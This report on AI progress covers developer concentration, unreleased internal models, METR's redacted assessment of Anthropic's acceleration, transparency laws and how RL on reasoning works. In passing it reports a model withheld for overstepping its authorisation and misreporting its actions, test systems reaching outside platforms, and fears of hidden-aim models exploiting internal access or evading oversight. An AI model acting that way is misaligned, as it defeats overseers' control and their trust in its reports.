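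This growing share has not yet opened a gap between the leaders. Anthropic matched OpenAI on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with about two-thirds of OpenAI's computing power. Lower-ranked developers will probably be affected first, as chips become harder for them to rent. Epoch thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic is the most likely cause of a 30% rise in chip rental prices in 2026.

### Whether few developers means large steps

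The argument for worrying about concentration depends on the assumption that a field with fewer developers advances in larger steps. As a crude test, suppose that only one company had existed from August 2025 to June 2026 and had released the same models on the same dates. The largest step in the best ECI score would have been 4.2 points with OpenAI alone, 5.9 with Anthropic alone, and 7.3 with Google alone, when Gemini 3 Pro replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 15 points a year, even Google's step equals less than six months of progress.

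The number of developers therefore matters much less than one might expect, as long as each of them releases models frequently. A company without rivals might release less often. OpenAI released nothing that scored higher than GPT-4 during the 352 days that GPT-4 led. This is consistent with competition making companies release sooner, but it is a single case, and OpenAI may have needed the time. At 15 points a year, a monopolist that released one model a year would produce public jumps of 15 points, even if its internal systems improved gradually.

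Two nearly equal developers are probably enough to prevent this, since neither can safely wait a year. Their rivalry helps much less against a change that reaches both at once. If a new training method gave OpenAI and Anthropic 15 points each in the same month, the field would make a year's progress in that month, while the lag between them would stay at zero.

The leading companies share enough suppliers that their progress could plausibly speed up or slow down together. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and has signed contracts with Amazon and Google. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, and has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, from the parent company of xAI, a direct competitor. A much better generation of chips, or a shortage of them, would affect most of these companies within a few months of each other.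 Shared suppliers can also limit sudden growth, since a developer can't quickly buy ten times as much capacity from a cloud company that has already rented out most of it. Still, short lags between developers are weak evidence against a jump by the whole field.

### When only the leader speeds up

The opposite risk is that one company speeds up and the others don't. If AI systems help with AI research, the company with the best system may benefit first.

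The months-behind measure would be slow to show that the leader had sped up. Suppose the second-best developer is four months behind and both are improving by 15 ECI points a year, so the gap is 15 × 4/12, or 5 points. Then the leader alone speeds up to 1.9 times its old rate, or 28.5 points a year (the section on AI's contribution to research discusses this factor). Four months later, the leader has gained 9.5 points and the follower 5. The follower has just reached the level the leader had when it sped up, so it is still four months behind, but the gap has grown from 5 points to 9.5.

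The lag in months starts growing only after that. A year after the leader sped up, the gap is 18.5 points and the lag is nearly eight months. If both companies had sped up equally, the gap would have stayed at 5 points and the lag would have fallen to about two months. Interpreting the lag therefore requires the gap in points as well. Both were small among the leading companies in June 2026.

Anthropic briefly seemed to be speeding up alone. In spring 2026 it announced Mythos, a model that represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found two ordinary explanations most plausible. The result might be a fluke or a catch-up after a period behind, or Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of computing power for training. An outside estimate put Mythos on trend on Epoch's index,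 but it was converted from Anthropic's own figures, so it wasn't an independent check. Later standings suggest that Anthropic didn't gain a lasting lead. It was one point ahead of OpenAI on the Intelligence Index in October, and PYMNTS's account implies that Google overtook both afterwards.

### Coordinating the pace

In 2026 Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and others called for AI developers to coordinate the pace of progress. Only a small group could realistically do this. Two companies can negotiate and check on each other far more easily than twenty, so concentration makes an agreement more feasible.

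The lags limit how much a small group of developers could achieve by pausing. If OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped improving their models in June 2026, Google and Meta would have caught up in about five months, improving at 15 points a year. If all five American developers had stopped, Alibaba would have needed six or seven months. Catching up might take longer than this, because followers learn from the leaders' products and Chinese companies have little computing power of their own. But an agreement between only the top two would probably not last long, since competitors would get closer to taking their customers each month.

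Coordination could make the steps between models either smaller or larger. If companies agreed to limit how much each new model improved on the last, progress would stay smooth. If they stopped training but continued their research, they might build up unused ideas, and the first models after the pause could be much better than the last ones before it. Competition normally prevents this buildup because a rival would use the ideas sooner. A call for coordination changes nothing until developers act on it, so it adds nothing to the score.

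### Label and scores

The concentration of frontier AI development fits the label "like ordinary technology". A few companies lead, but they follow one another closely, and several others sell somewhat weaker models.

The score for jumps is −1, because the closest rival now matches a leading model in about three months instead of almost a year. The open-weight lag has grown by about a month, which is too little to offset that change. The leaders' growing share of computing power doesn't affect the score, because it hasn't lengthened the lags between them so far. The score depends on including GPT-4's long lead, as the rule about changes since the start of 2024 requires. With a starting date in mid-2024, it would be 0.

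The score for speed is 0 because there is no direct evidence on whether a field with more developers and the same total computing power would have progressed faster or slower.

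## How far internal systems run ahead of public ones

All the lags between developers given so far are based on models that people outside the company could test, so they would not reflect a much stronger model running only inside OpenAI or Anthropic. This is a practical concern, because Anthropic had several unreleased models in the autumn of 2026. How much it matters depends on how far ahead such models are, and on whether keeping them internal changes progress itself or only what outsiders see of it.

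### What a developer can hide

A developer can hide a finished model, the method behind it, or the way it uses its own models in research.

Keeping a model internal mainly affects outsiders, to whom steady progress can then look sudden. Rivals miss out on little technical knowledge, because a released product reveals little about how its developer built it. But they can't use the model, so if it is good at programming or running experiments, its developer has a research tool that nobody else can buy.

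A developer can pull ahead of its rivals by keeping a training method secret, and the size of its lead depends on how long the method stays secret. Suppose two companies are level, each gaining 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and one finds a method that adds another 5 points a year. If its rival works out the method in four months, the gap reaches 5 × 4/12, or about 1.7 points, and stops growing. If the rival takes two years, the gap reaches 10 points, which is eight months of progress at the old rate.

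If a company doesn't report that AI models do a growing share of its research, outsiders who are unaware of this will expect its old pace to continue and be surprised by how fast it moves. Using AI in research may also open a real gap between developers, which belongs under AI's contribution to AI research.

### How long models stay inside

Developers seldom publish the date they finished training a model, and even more rarely the date employees began using it. The table lists cases with at least one usable date before release. The Anthropic models at the bottom are listed under codenames from METR's November 2026 report on the company.

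| Model | Training finished | First internal use | Release | Time inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | unknown | 14 March 2023 | about 7 months |
| o3 | by 20 December 2024 | unknown | 16 April 2025 | about 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | unknown | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, to selected organisations only | 6 weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | by late September 2026 | unknown | none | open-ended |
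| Model 2 | July 2026 | unknown | none by 5 November 2026 | 3 to 4 months so far |
| Model 3 | August–September 2026 | unknown | none by 5 November 2026 | 1 to 3 months so far |
| Model 4 | September–October 2026 | unknown | none by 5 November 2026 | up to 2 months so far |

Secrecy is only part of why the public gets models later than the companies that build them. OpenAI held GPT-4 for seven months before release and spent much of that time testing and adjusting it. It announced o3's test results in December 2024, so the public knew roughly what the model could do months before it went on sale in April 2025. The version it released differed from the one it had announced.

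Claude Mythos Preview also shows that a restricted model need not be secret. Anthropic first used it internally on 24 February 2026, according to its system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version in March. In April Anthropic announced the model but gave it only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Most people had to wait for Claude Fable 5 in June, about three and a half months after Anthropic's employees had started using Mythos, though anyone could read Anthropic's account of Mythos's abilities for the last two of those months.

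OpenAI, by contrast, held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done. The lighter GPT-6.1 Sol still went on sale, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. A developer can keep training from a model it has decided not to release, so it keeps whatever the earlier training achieved even though customers never get that model.

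OpenAI also used GPT-6.2 Astra internally before releasing it. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI assessed the model's behaviour and improved the isolation of its research environments before widening internal use of the model in Codex, its programming tool. By then it had also built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. In a review of the model's system card, thezvi notes that OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it has deployed *externally* that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. An earlier internal model may have met the threshold, but the wording does not establish that one did.

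The three Anthropic models are the best evidence of a lead that outsiders could not see. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the months when their training runs ended and reports that employees were already using the company's most capable internal model. The codenames don't show whether any of the three has since been released to customers under a product name.

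If Anthropic gains 28.5 ECI points a year (1.9 times 15), an internal model three months ahead of its public one is about 7 points better. This assumes that acceleration on Anthropic's own index carries over to Epoch's, which may be wrong. In June 2026 the best public models of Anthropic and Google, the second and third developers, were about 6 points apart. A three-month release gap could therefore be worth as many points as the difference between the two companies' public models, although Google presumably has unreleased models too.

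This evidence doesn't show that developers now keep models internal for longer. o3 and Model 2 were internal for three to four months, compared with seven for GPT-4. If progress is now twice as fast, three and a half months bring as much progress as seven did then, so the capability gap between internal and public models may be about the same as in early 2023. Developers have also withheld models altogether before. METR's list includes one called "Unreleased 2022", and OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over most of 2019 because it feared misuse. But it seems new for both leading developers to keep a flagship model from the general public on safety grounds within a single year.

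### What unreleased models add to the measured trend

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the acceleration factor for Anthropic's models at 1.9. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put it at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic had not yet released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

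Including the unreleased models adds only 0.2 years of progress at the old rate over a year, or about ten weeks. METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 comfortably includes the lower estimate without them. The unreleased models are also newer than the released ones, so if progress was still speeding up during 2026, including them would have raised the estimate even if Anthropic had released them as soon as it finished them.

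The shape of the trend may matter more than the ten weeks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that with internal models included, Anthropic's progress looks more like a line that has become steeper than like one step up with Mythos followed by a return to the old rate. Someone who looked only at public models could argue for the single step. If this is right, secrecy delayed the news and also made a faster but continuous process look like a jump.

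The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, goes further and argues that the acceleration is visible only when internal models are counted. That is too strong, since the system card had already reported 1.7. Three extra models are also little evidence for distinguishing a jump from gradual change. Still, in this case the public and internal records favoured different answers to whether AI advances in jumps.

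### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about a hundred pages and agreed that the company could remove any non-public information from the published version. In return, METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on it. METR's findings did depend on the removed material, which included more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative.

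The public knows roughly what kind of evidence is missing. METR saw test scores for Anthropic's internal models, records of how efficiently the company trains them, computing power by type of work, employee surveys, and analyses of what might slow progress. thezvi reports that Anthropic removed the detailed description of this data and the analysis of bottlenecks. The redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic also refused a small number of METR's requests, and the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics.

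Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said Anthropic was not publishing what drives the speedup because the information is commercially sensitive and might give other companies a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

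Both reasons are plausible, and an outsider can't tell which one explains the redactions. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public and had ordinary reasons to guard its methods. But either reason implies that Anthropic believes it knows something useful that its rivals don't. The redactions are therefore some evidence of secret methods, which can create a real gap. They are weaker evidence that the methods are as valuable as Anthropic thinks, because companies often overrate their trade secrets and a rival may have found the same thing without announcing it.

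The differences between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report give some idea of how much the public misses. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speedup from AI but put it below twofold, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It judged that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was therefore defensible as worded, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

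The same difficulty had come up earlier in the year. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because an employee survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and that survey, none of which the public could examine. Much of this evidence was missing from the report even before any redaction.

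### Whether disclosure is shrinking

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which a group of mainly Stanford researchers compiles, scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their data, computing power and models, and about how people use those models. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. The researchers found that companies were most secretive about the data and computing power used in training, and about the use and effects of their models after release.

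Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The 2025 edition added new questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and xAI got only 14 points. IBM got 95, which shows that a company can answer the questions, though IBM has no frontier model to protect. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon scored in the middle. The questions are also mostly about models on the market, so the scores provide little information about internal ones.

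Disclosure may have improved on internal use specifically. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) both have sections on internal deployment. Outside evaluators have also gained access. METR had mostly tested single models, but its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess whole companies using information requested from them. Less than a year later, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. A handful of evaluators now learn much more about how companies build their models than they did in 2024, though the general public learns less.

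Before most of this happened, Charlotte Stix and colleagues at the evaluation company Apollo Research warned about internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). They reasoned that once a developer's best model can do AI research, it is most valuable inside the company. The developer uses it to build a better successor, which is more valuable still, so the incentive to keep the best system inside grows with each round. Outsiders have judged AI progress largely by what companies release, so they might miss the acceleration entirely. Stix and colleagues feared that a model with hidden aims could exploit its access to the company's systems, or that a company could gain great power with no outside check. They proposed internal rules on who may use such models and for what, a body to oversee that use, and confidential reports to governments.

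The events of 2026 partly support this argument. Anthropic's strongest models helped with its research before customers could use them, and most people learned of it from METR. The expected incentive to stop selling has not appeared so far. OpenAI replaced its shelved flagship within two months, and both companies kept releasing models rapidly. They need the revenue to pay for computing power, and a company that stopped selling its best models would soon lose customers to the other. That pressure could weaken if internal research became worth more than sales, which is roughly what Apollo predicts for a later stage.

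### What the law requires on internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American state law to directly address internal use of frontier models. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risk, including risk from its internal use of a model and from the model evading oversight. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house.

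Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public does not see these summaries, because the law exempts them from public-records requests. The developer must publish a full transparency report only when it makes a new model available to others. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Employees who report a catastrophic danger have legal protection against retaliation.

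New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows the California law, including the requirement that developers publish a framework, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Neither state requires a company to tell the public that an unreleased model exists.

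The European Union's AI Act places duties for the most capable general-purpose models on companies that offer them in the EU, and it exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market. But a company planning to sell a model there must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its training will pass 10^25 operations, which can be months before release. Developers that follow the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act must also assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally.

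These rules give governments some warning of what is happening inside the companies, but they do not spread methods among developers, so they do not narrow any gap between rivals.

### How secrets get out

A high score for jumps would require secrets to last. In AI they have tended not to.

OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning, is the best test so far of how long a company can keep a method to itself. OpenAI released a preview in September 2024 but didn't publish the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. Google released a reasoning model 98 days after the preview. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 130 days after the preview, with a public description of how it had trained the model. The release of o1 had already shown competitors that such a model could be built, which is a large part of knowing how to build one. Competitors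 don't get that evidence when a company uses a method only in unreleased models, so the o1 case may understate how long such a method would stay exclusive.

Knowledge also spreads when employees change companies. The leading American developers are clustered around San Francisco, and California law voids nearly all agreements that forbid an employee to join a competitor. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired a group of OpenAI researchers, including some who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, and made one of them chief scientist of its new superintelligence laboratory. Departing employees may not take documents, but they remember which experiments failed. Hiring, unlike imitation, can spread methods that have never reached a product.

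*Distillation*, or training one model on another's outputs, passes on abilities without revealing how the original model was trained. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Developers now try to prevent this, and thezvi reports that OpenAI strengthened its protections with GPT-6.2. Because distillation requires access to a model, it spreads the abilities of released models but not unreleased ones. This gives developers another reason to keep their best models internal.

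Accidents have revealed the existence and behaviour of internal models. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported security incidents in which test versions of their systems had reached other organisations' platforms over the internet. Governments and rivals can learn something from such reports about what the models can do, but only when something has gone wrong and someone has noticed.

Evaluators inside the companies are a steadier source. Anthropic has committed to *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work within the company, and McCandlish presents METR's assessment as a separate example of why they are useful. Such experts can publish only what their terms of access allow. METR told the public how fast Anthropic's models were improving but had to leave out most of the reasons. What it published may still be the more useful part, since governments need to know the pace of improvement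 more than how it was achieved.

Released models show no sign that a secret method has given any lab a lasting lead. Recently, the closest rival has matched each leading model within about three and a half months. thezvi reports that Epoch AI's index had Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra nearly tied in November 2026. If Anthropic's methods are giving it an advantage, either that advantage is still confined to its unreleased models or OpenAI has equivalent ones.

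### Label and scores

Secrecy and internal use resemble neither evolution nor engineering. Makers of ordinary products also guard trade secrets, but they seldom use an unreleased product to design the next one.

The score for jumps is a weak +1. Released models used to give outsiders a reasonable, if delayed, picture of the frontier. That picture is now less reliable, because both leading developers have kept a flagship model from the general public and because Anthropic's internal record differed from its public one. The release gap alone would score 0, since developers do not clearly hold models back longer than GPT-4 was held. A +2 would require a jump of a year or more on a broad measure, and unreleased models at Anthropic add only ten weeks.

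The score for speed is 0. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions implies that its secrecy slows other developers, which would point to −1. But Anthropic benefits from that claim, and frontier developers were already withholding their methods before 2024. For example, OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, data or training method.

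## What reinforcement learning on reasoning selects for

Outside researchers have been studying reinforcement learning (RL) on reasoning in detail since January 2025, when DeepSeek described how it had trained R1. RL on reasoning is the part of AI development that most resembles natural selection. A model tries many things, most of them fail, and training strengthens whatever worked. This resemblance matters for forecasting only if RL fails to select for usefulness, as evolution failed to select for technology, and that depends on what earns a reward.

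### One training step

A training step starts with a batch of problems whose answers a program can check. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual checker, which gives a reward of 1 if the final answer to a maths problem is exactly right or a piece of code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Researchers therefore call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model writes several answers to each problem, showing its reasoning. The answers differ because the model picks each *token* (a word or part of one) partly at random.

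The training software then compares each answer with the rest of its group. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, start from a common version of the method, which computes a *group-relative advantage* for each answer:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

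Finally, the software adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output. It raises the probability of every token in the two right answers and lowers it for every token in the six wrong ones, in proportion to the advantages. A cap limits the change in each step. The software then moves on to the next batch. Khatri and colleagues normally used batches of 48 problems with 16 answers each, and their longest run took 7,400 steps.

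The size of the push depends on how often the model already succeeds:

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces a correct answer most strongly when correct answers are rare. But if all eight answers fail, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Like natural selection, this version of RL can only favour something that has already appeared at least once.

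The reward also applies to the whole answer, so a mistake in a solution that reaches the right result gets the same reward as the good steps around it. That undeserved reward averages out only over a large number of other answers.

### Grown or designed

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that AI is "grown more than designed". He means that a model comes mostly from repeating a simple optimisation step many times with an enormous amount of computing power, and that nobody can fully describe the resulting system. He calls OpenAI's large training runs experiments and admits that their results sometimes surprise the company.

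Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* objects that such language can sound inflammatory coming from the people who built the model. It adds that OpenAI, which has a share sale ahead, might gain from laws that slowed its competitors. Both complaints are reasonable, but neither addresses the description of the method, which also fits R1, since nobody at DeepSeek wrote that model's skills by hand.

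"Grown" still covers many different processes, and this one differs from evolution in two main ways. The training software calculates, for each weight, which direction of change would make the right answers more likely, whereas mutations occur regardless of whether they help. More importantly, people choose the target. They pick the problems, write the checker, and change both when they don't like the result. Khatri and colleagues, for example, permanently dropped any problem that the model solved at least 90% of the time, because the model had little left to learn from it. This is closer to the monkey breeding in Ngo's thought experiment than to natural selection.

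RL on reasoning rewards a model for solving problems, or at least for passing a checker that stands in for solving them. Christiano explained the human leap in technological ability by arguing that evolution had not selected for that ability for millions of years, so many easy improvements were left unmade. In RL, a model that gets slightly better at algebra is rewarded in the same training step, so easy improvements in algebra have no time to accumulate. By his argument, progress on the things RL rewards should be smooth.

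Training before RL on reasoning fits his account of evolution better. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, and any reasoning ability it gains is a by-product. Developers also rewarded answers that people preferred, so they never neglected usefulness entirely. But models could still have accumulated reasoning ability that nobody had selected for, which developers would then have exploited when they switched to RL on reasoning.

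### Learning within a lifetime

Pope instead attributes the human leap to culture, because nearly everything an animal learns is otherwise lost when it dies. If a brain updates itself twice a second, one person makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes a single change to the gene pool. Even if culture passed on only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learned, it would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. Pope therefore argues that a leap was close to inevitable once human ancestors could pass on knowledge at all, even with no sudden improvement in the brain.

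AI training doesn't waste computing power on that scale. Developers usually train a new model from scratch, but each leading model uses far more computing power than the one before. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used a ninth as much as the newest one. Reusing all of that work would add about 11%, compared with the factor of 100,000 that humans gained from culture.

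RL on reasoning has a faint version of the gap. In the main experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a model could write about 14,000 tokens on a single problem, trying approaches and abandoning the ones that failed. The software then discards the text, and the model keeps at most one bit of information from it, because the only feedback is whether the answer passed or failed. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that an hour of RL gives a model between a thousand and a million times less information than an hour of pretraining.

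Getting past this bottleneck is unlikely to produce a sudden thousandfold gain, because every developer already knows a way around it. They can train a model directly on the full text of good answers, as they do in distillation.

Pope's argument addresses only one explanation of the human leap. He asserts that ancestral brains improved smoothly, but Yudkowsky disputes this. If better brain design caused the leap, the lack of a counterpart in AI training proves little. Pope also leaves open two routes to a fast takeoff: AI that contributes to AI research, and AI that seeks out its own training data, for example by running biology experiments far faster than people could. He expects neither to produce as large a relative jump as culture did. RL on reasoning partly follows the second route, because the model produces the answers it learns from, though people still supply the problems and the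 checker.

### Whether RL teaches anything new

DeepSeek's best-known experiment was R1-Zero, a variant of R1 made by applying RL directly to a *base model*, one that has only been through pretraining. Khatri and colleagues note that the RL stage took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the computing power used for pretraining. Many researchers took the experiment to mean that a model could invent ways of reasoning on its own, such as checking and revising its work, much as earlier game-playing systems had discovered new strategies.

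Yue and colleagues tested this by giving base models more attempts at each problem. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* answers is right. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it within *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A made-up example shows why the number of attempts matters. A base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. RL raises the success rate on A to 90% and lowers it on B to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 11% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the RL model solves only A.

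Yue and colleagues found this pattern on every benchmark they tried. On a maths test called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the difference. On a simpler maths test, they read a base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest questions it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, while distillation from a stronger model can teach it new ones.

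Work published in 2026 agrees that RL mostly strengthens solutions a model could already produce, but questions whether that is all it does. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes falling scores at 256 attempts mostly to training for too long on problems the model can already solve. If one answer in eight is right, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is already almost exactly 1. More training on the problem cannot raise that chance, but can still narrow the range of solutions the model tries. In the paper's run, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised average accuracy on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, but cut the score at 256 attempts from 75.2% to 70.6%.

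Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, the score at 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This training needs a rule that penalises wrong answers outright, because the group-relative formula produces no update when every answer is wrong. However, a model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it, since a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 about 77% of the time.

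Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared 16 answers per question from a model before and after RL on maths, and sorted them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the RL answers used a faster binary search. Sixteen samples are too few to show that the base model could never use these strategies, and Cheng and colleagues prove that RL can widen the range of solvable problems just by making rare strategies more common.

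Chess allows a cleaner test, because researchers can control all of a model's training data and measure the probability it gives to every legal move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on human games, then used RL to train them on puzzles with a single best move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of a correct move that had started below 5%, but it also made wrong moves more likely.

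Studies disagree about what RL changes inside the models. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that start near zero and grow during RL, along with others that RL only amplifies. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RL changes the final output but not the model's internal representation of arithmetic errors. The findings may differ because the two studies looked at different things.

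A teacher can also supply the first success that RL needs. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes finding problems at the edge of a model's ability, giving it targeted guidance on them, and then using RL to reinforce what it learned. This raised scores for three model families, both with one attempt and with 256.

So RL mostly makes existing abilities reliable and sometimes builds on very rare ones, which is close to how a breeder works. This suggests that RL alone will not make a model jump far beyond its pretraining, but it also supports the idea that pretraining had left unused abilities that RL could then release quickly.

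### How far the returns can be predicted

If RL collects easy improvements as they appear, its returns should follow a smooth curve. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours checking this and found that an S-shaped curve fits well:

score = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the score before RL, *A* is the ceiling, *C* is the computing power used so far, *C*mid is the amount needed for half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. For example, a model that starts at 0.25 with a ceiling of 0.61 and *B* = 2 reaches 0.43 at *C*mid, 0.54 at twice that amount and 0.59 at four times that amount.

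A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the next 50,000. Animal breeders usually can't predict their results that closely. This is strong evidence that the average score on the kinds of problems used in training, which were maths and code in these experiments, changes predictably.

The ceiling was less orderly. Small differences between the software that writes answers and the software that updates the weights had been distorting the training signal. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling in one setup from 0.52 to 0.61. This is the sort of simple, powerful and overlooked improvement that Ngo had in mind, but it was not overlooked for long. The Chinese developer MiniMax had already found the problem and published it, and the fix made little difference to a model of the same size once the rest of the training recipe was better.

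Cheng and colleagues repeated the forecasting exercise with tasks outside the training data. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of RL, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the computing power. Maths scores stayed close to the forecasts, while coding and planning scores deviated more. Progress was smooth on the target and rougher elsewhere, as Christiano's argument implies, although the roughness looked like noise rather than sudden leaps.

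Returns from RL can be predictable but poor. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord used OpenAI's published results to compare RL with *inference*, the computing power a model uses when it answers. He found that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference typically takes 10,000 times as much RL. Developers could make such large increases at first because they started with very little RL. OpenAI's o3 used more than ten times as much RL as o1, and R1-Zero's RL could have grown about 27-fold before it used as much computing power as its pretraining. Once RL reaches that level, each further tenfold increase multiplies the total computing power needed for training.

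Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies, fairly, that the data on RL scaling is thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. Ord's ratio also might not hold for better base models. Shen and colleagues found that chess models with more pretraining improved faster during RL and scored higher after it, and saw the same pattern in a language model trained on maths. RL may therefore keep producing gains as long as pretraining improves, though much of their pace would then depend on pretraining.

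### What a checker cannot reward

So far this section has covered problems whose answers a program can check, but much valuable work has no such answer. Nobody can write a test for whether a research question is worth a year of work, whether a business plan is sensible, or what a client with a vague request wants.

Some of these judgements can eventually be checked, but far too slowly for reinforcement learning. Suppose a program takes ten minutes to test a piece of code, and a laboratory takes three months to learn whether a research direction was any good. One machine could run about 13,000 code tests in those three months. Even then, the research result would be hard to interpret, because a good idea can fail through bad luck or poor execution.

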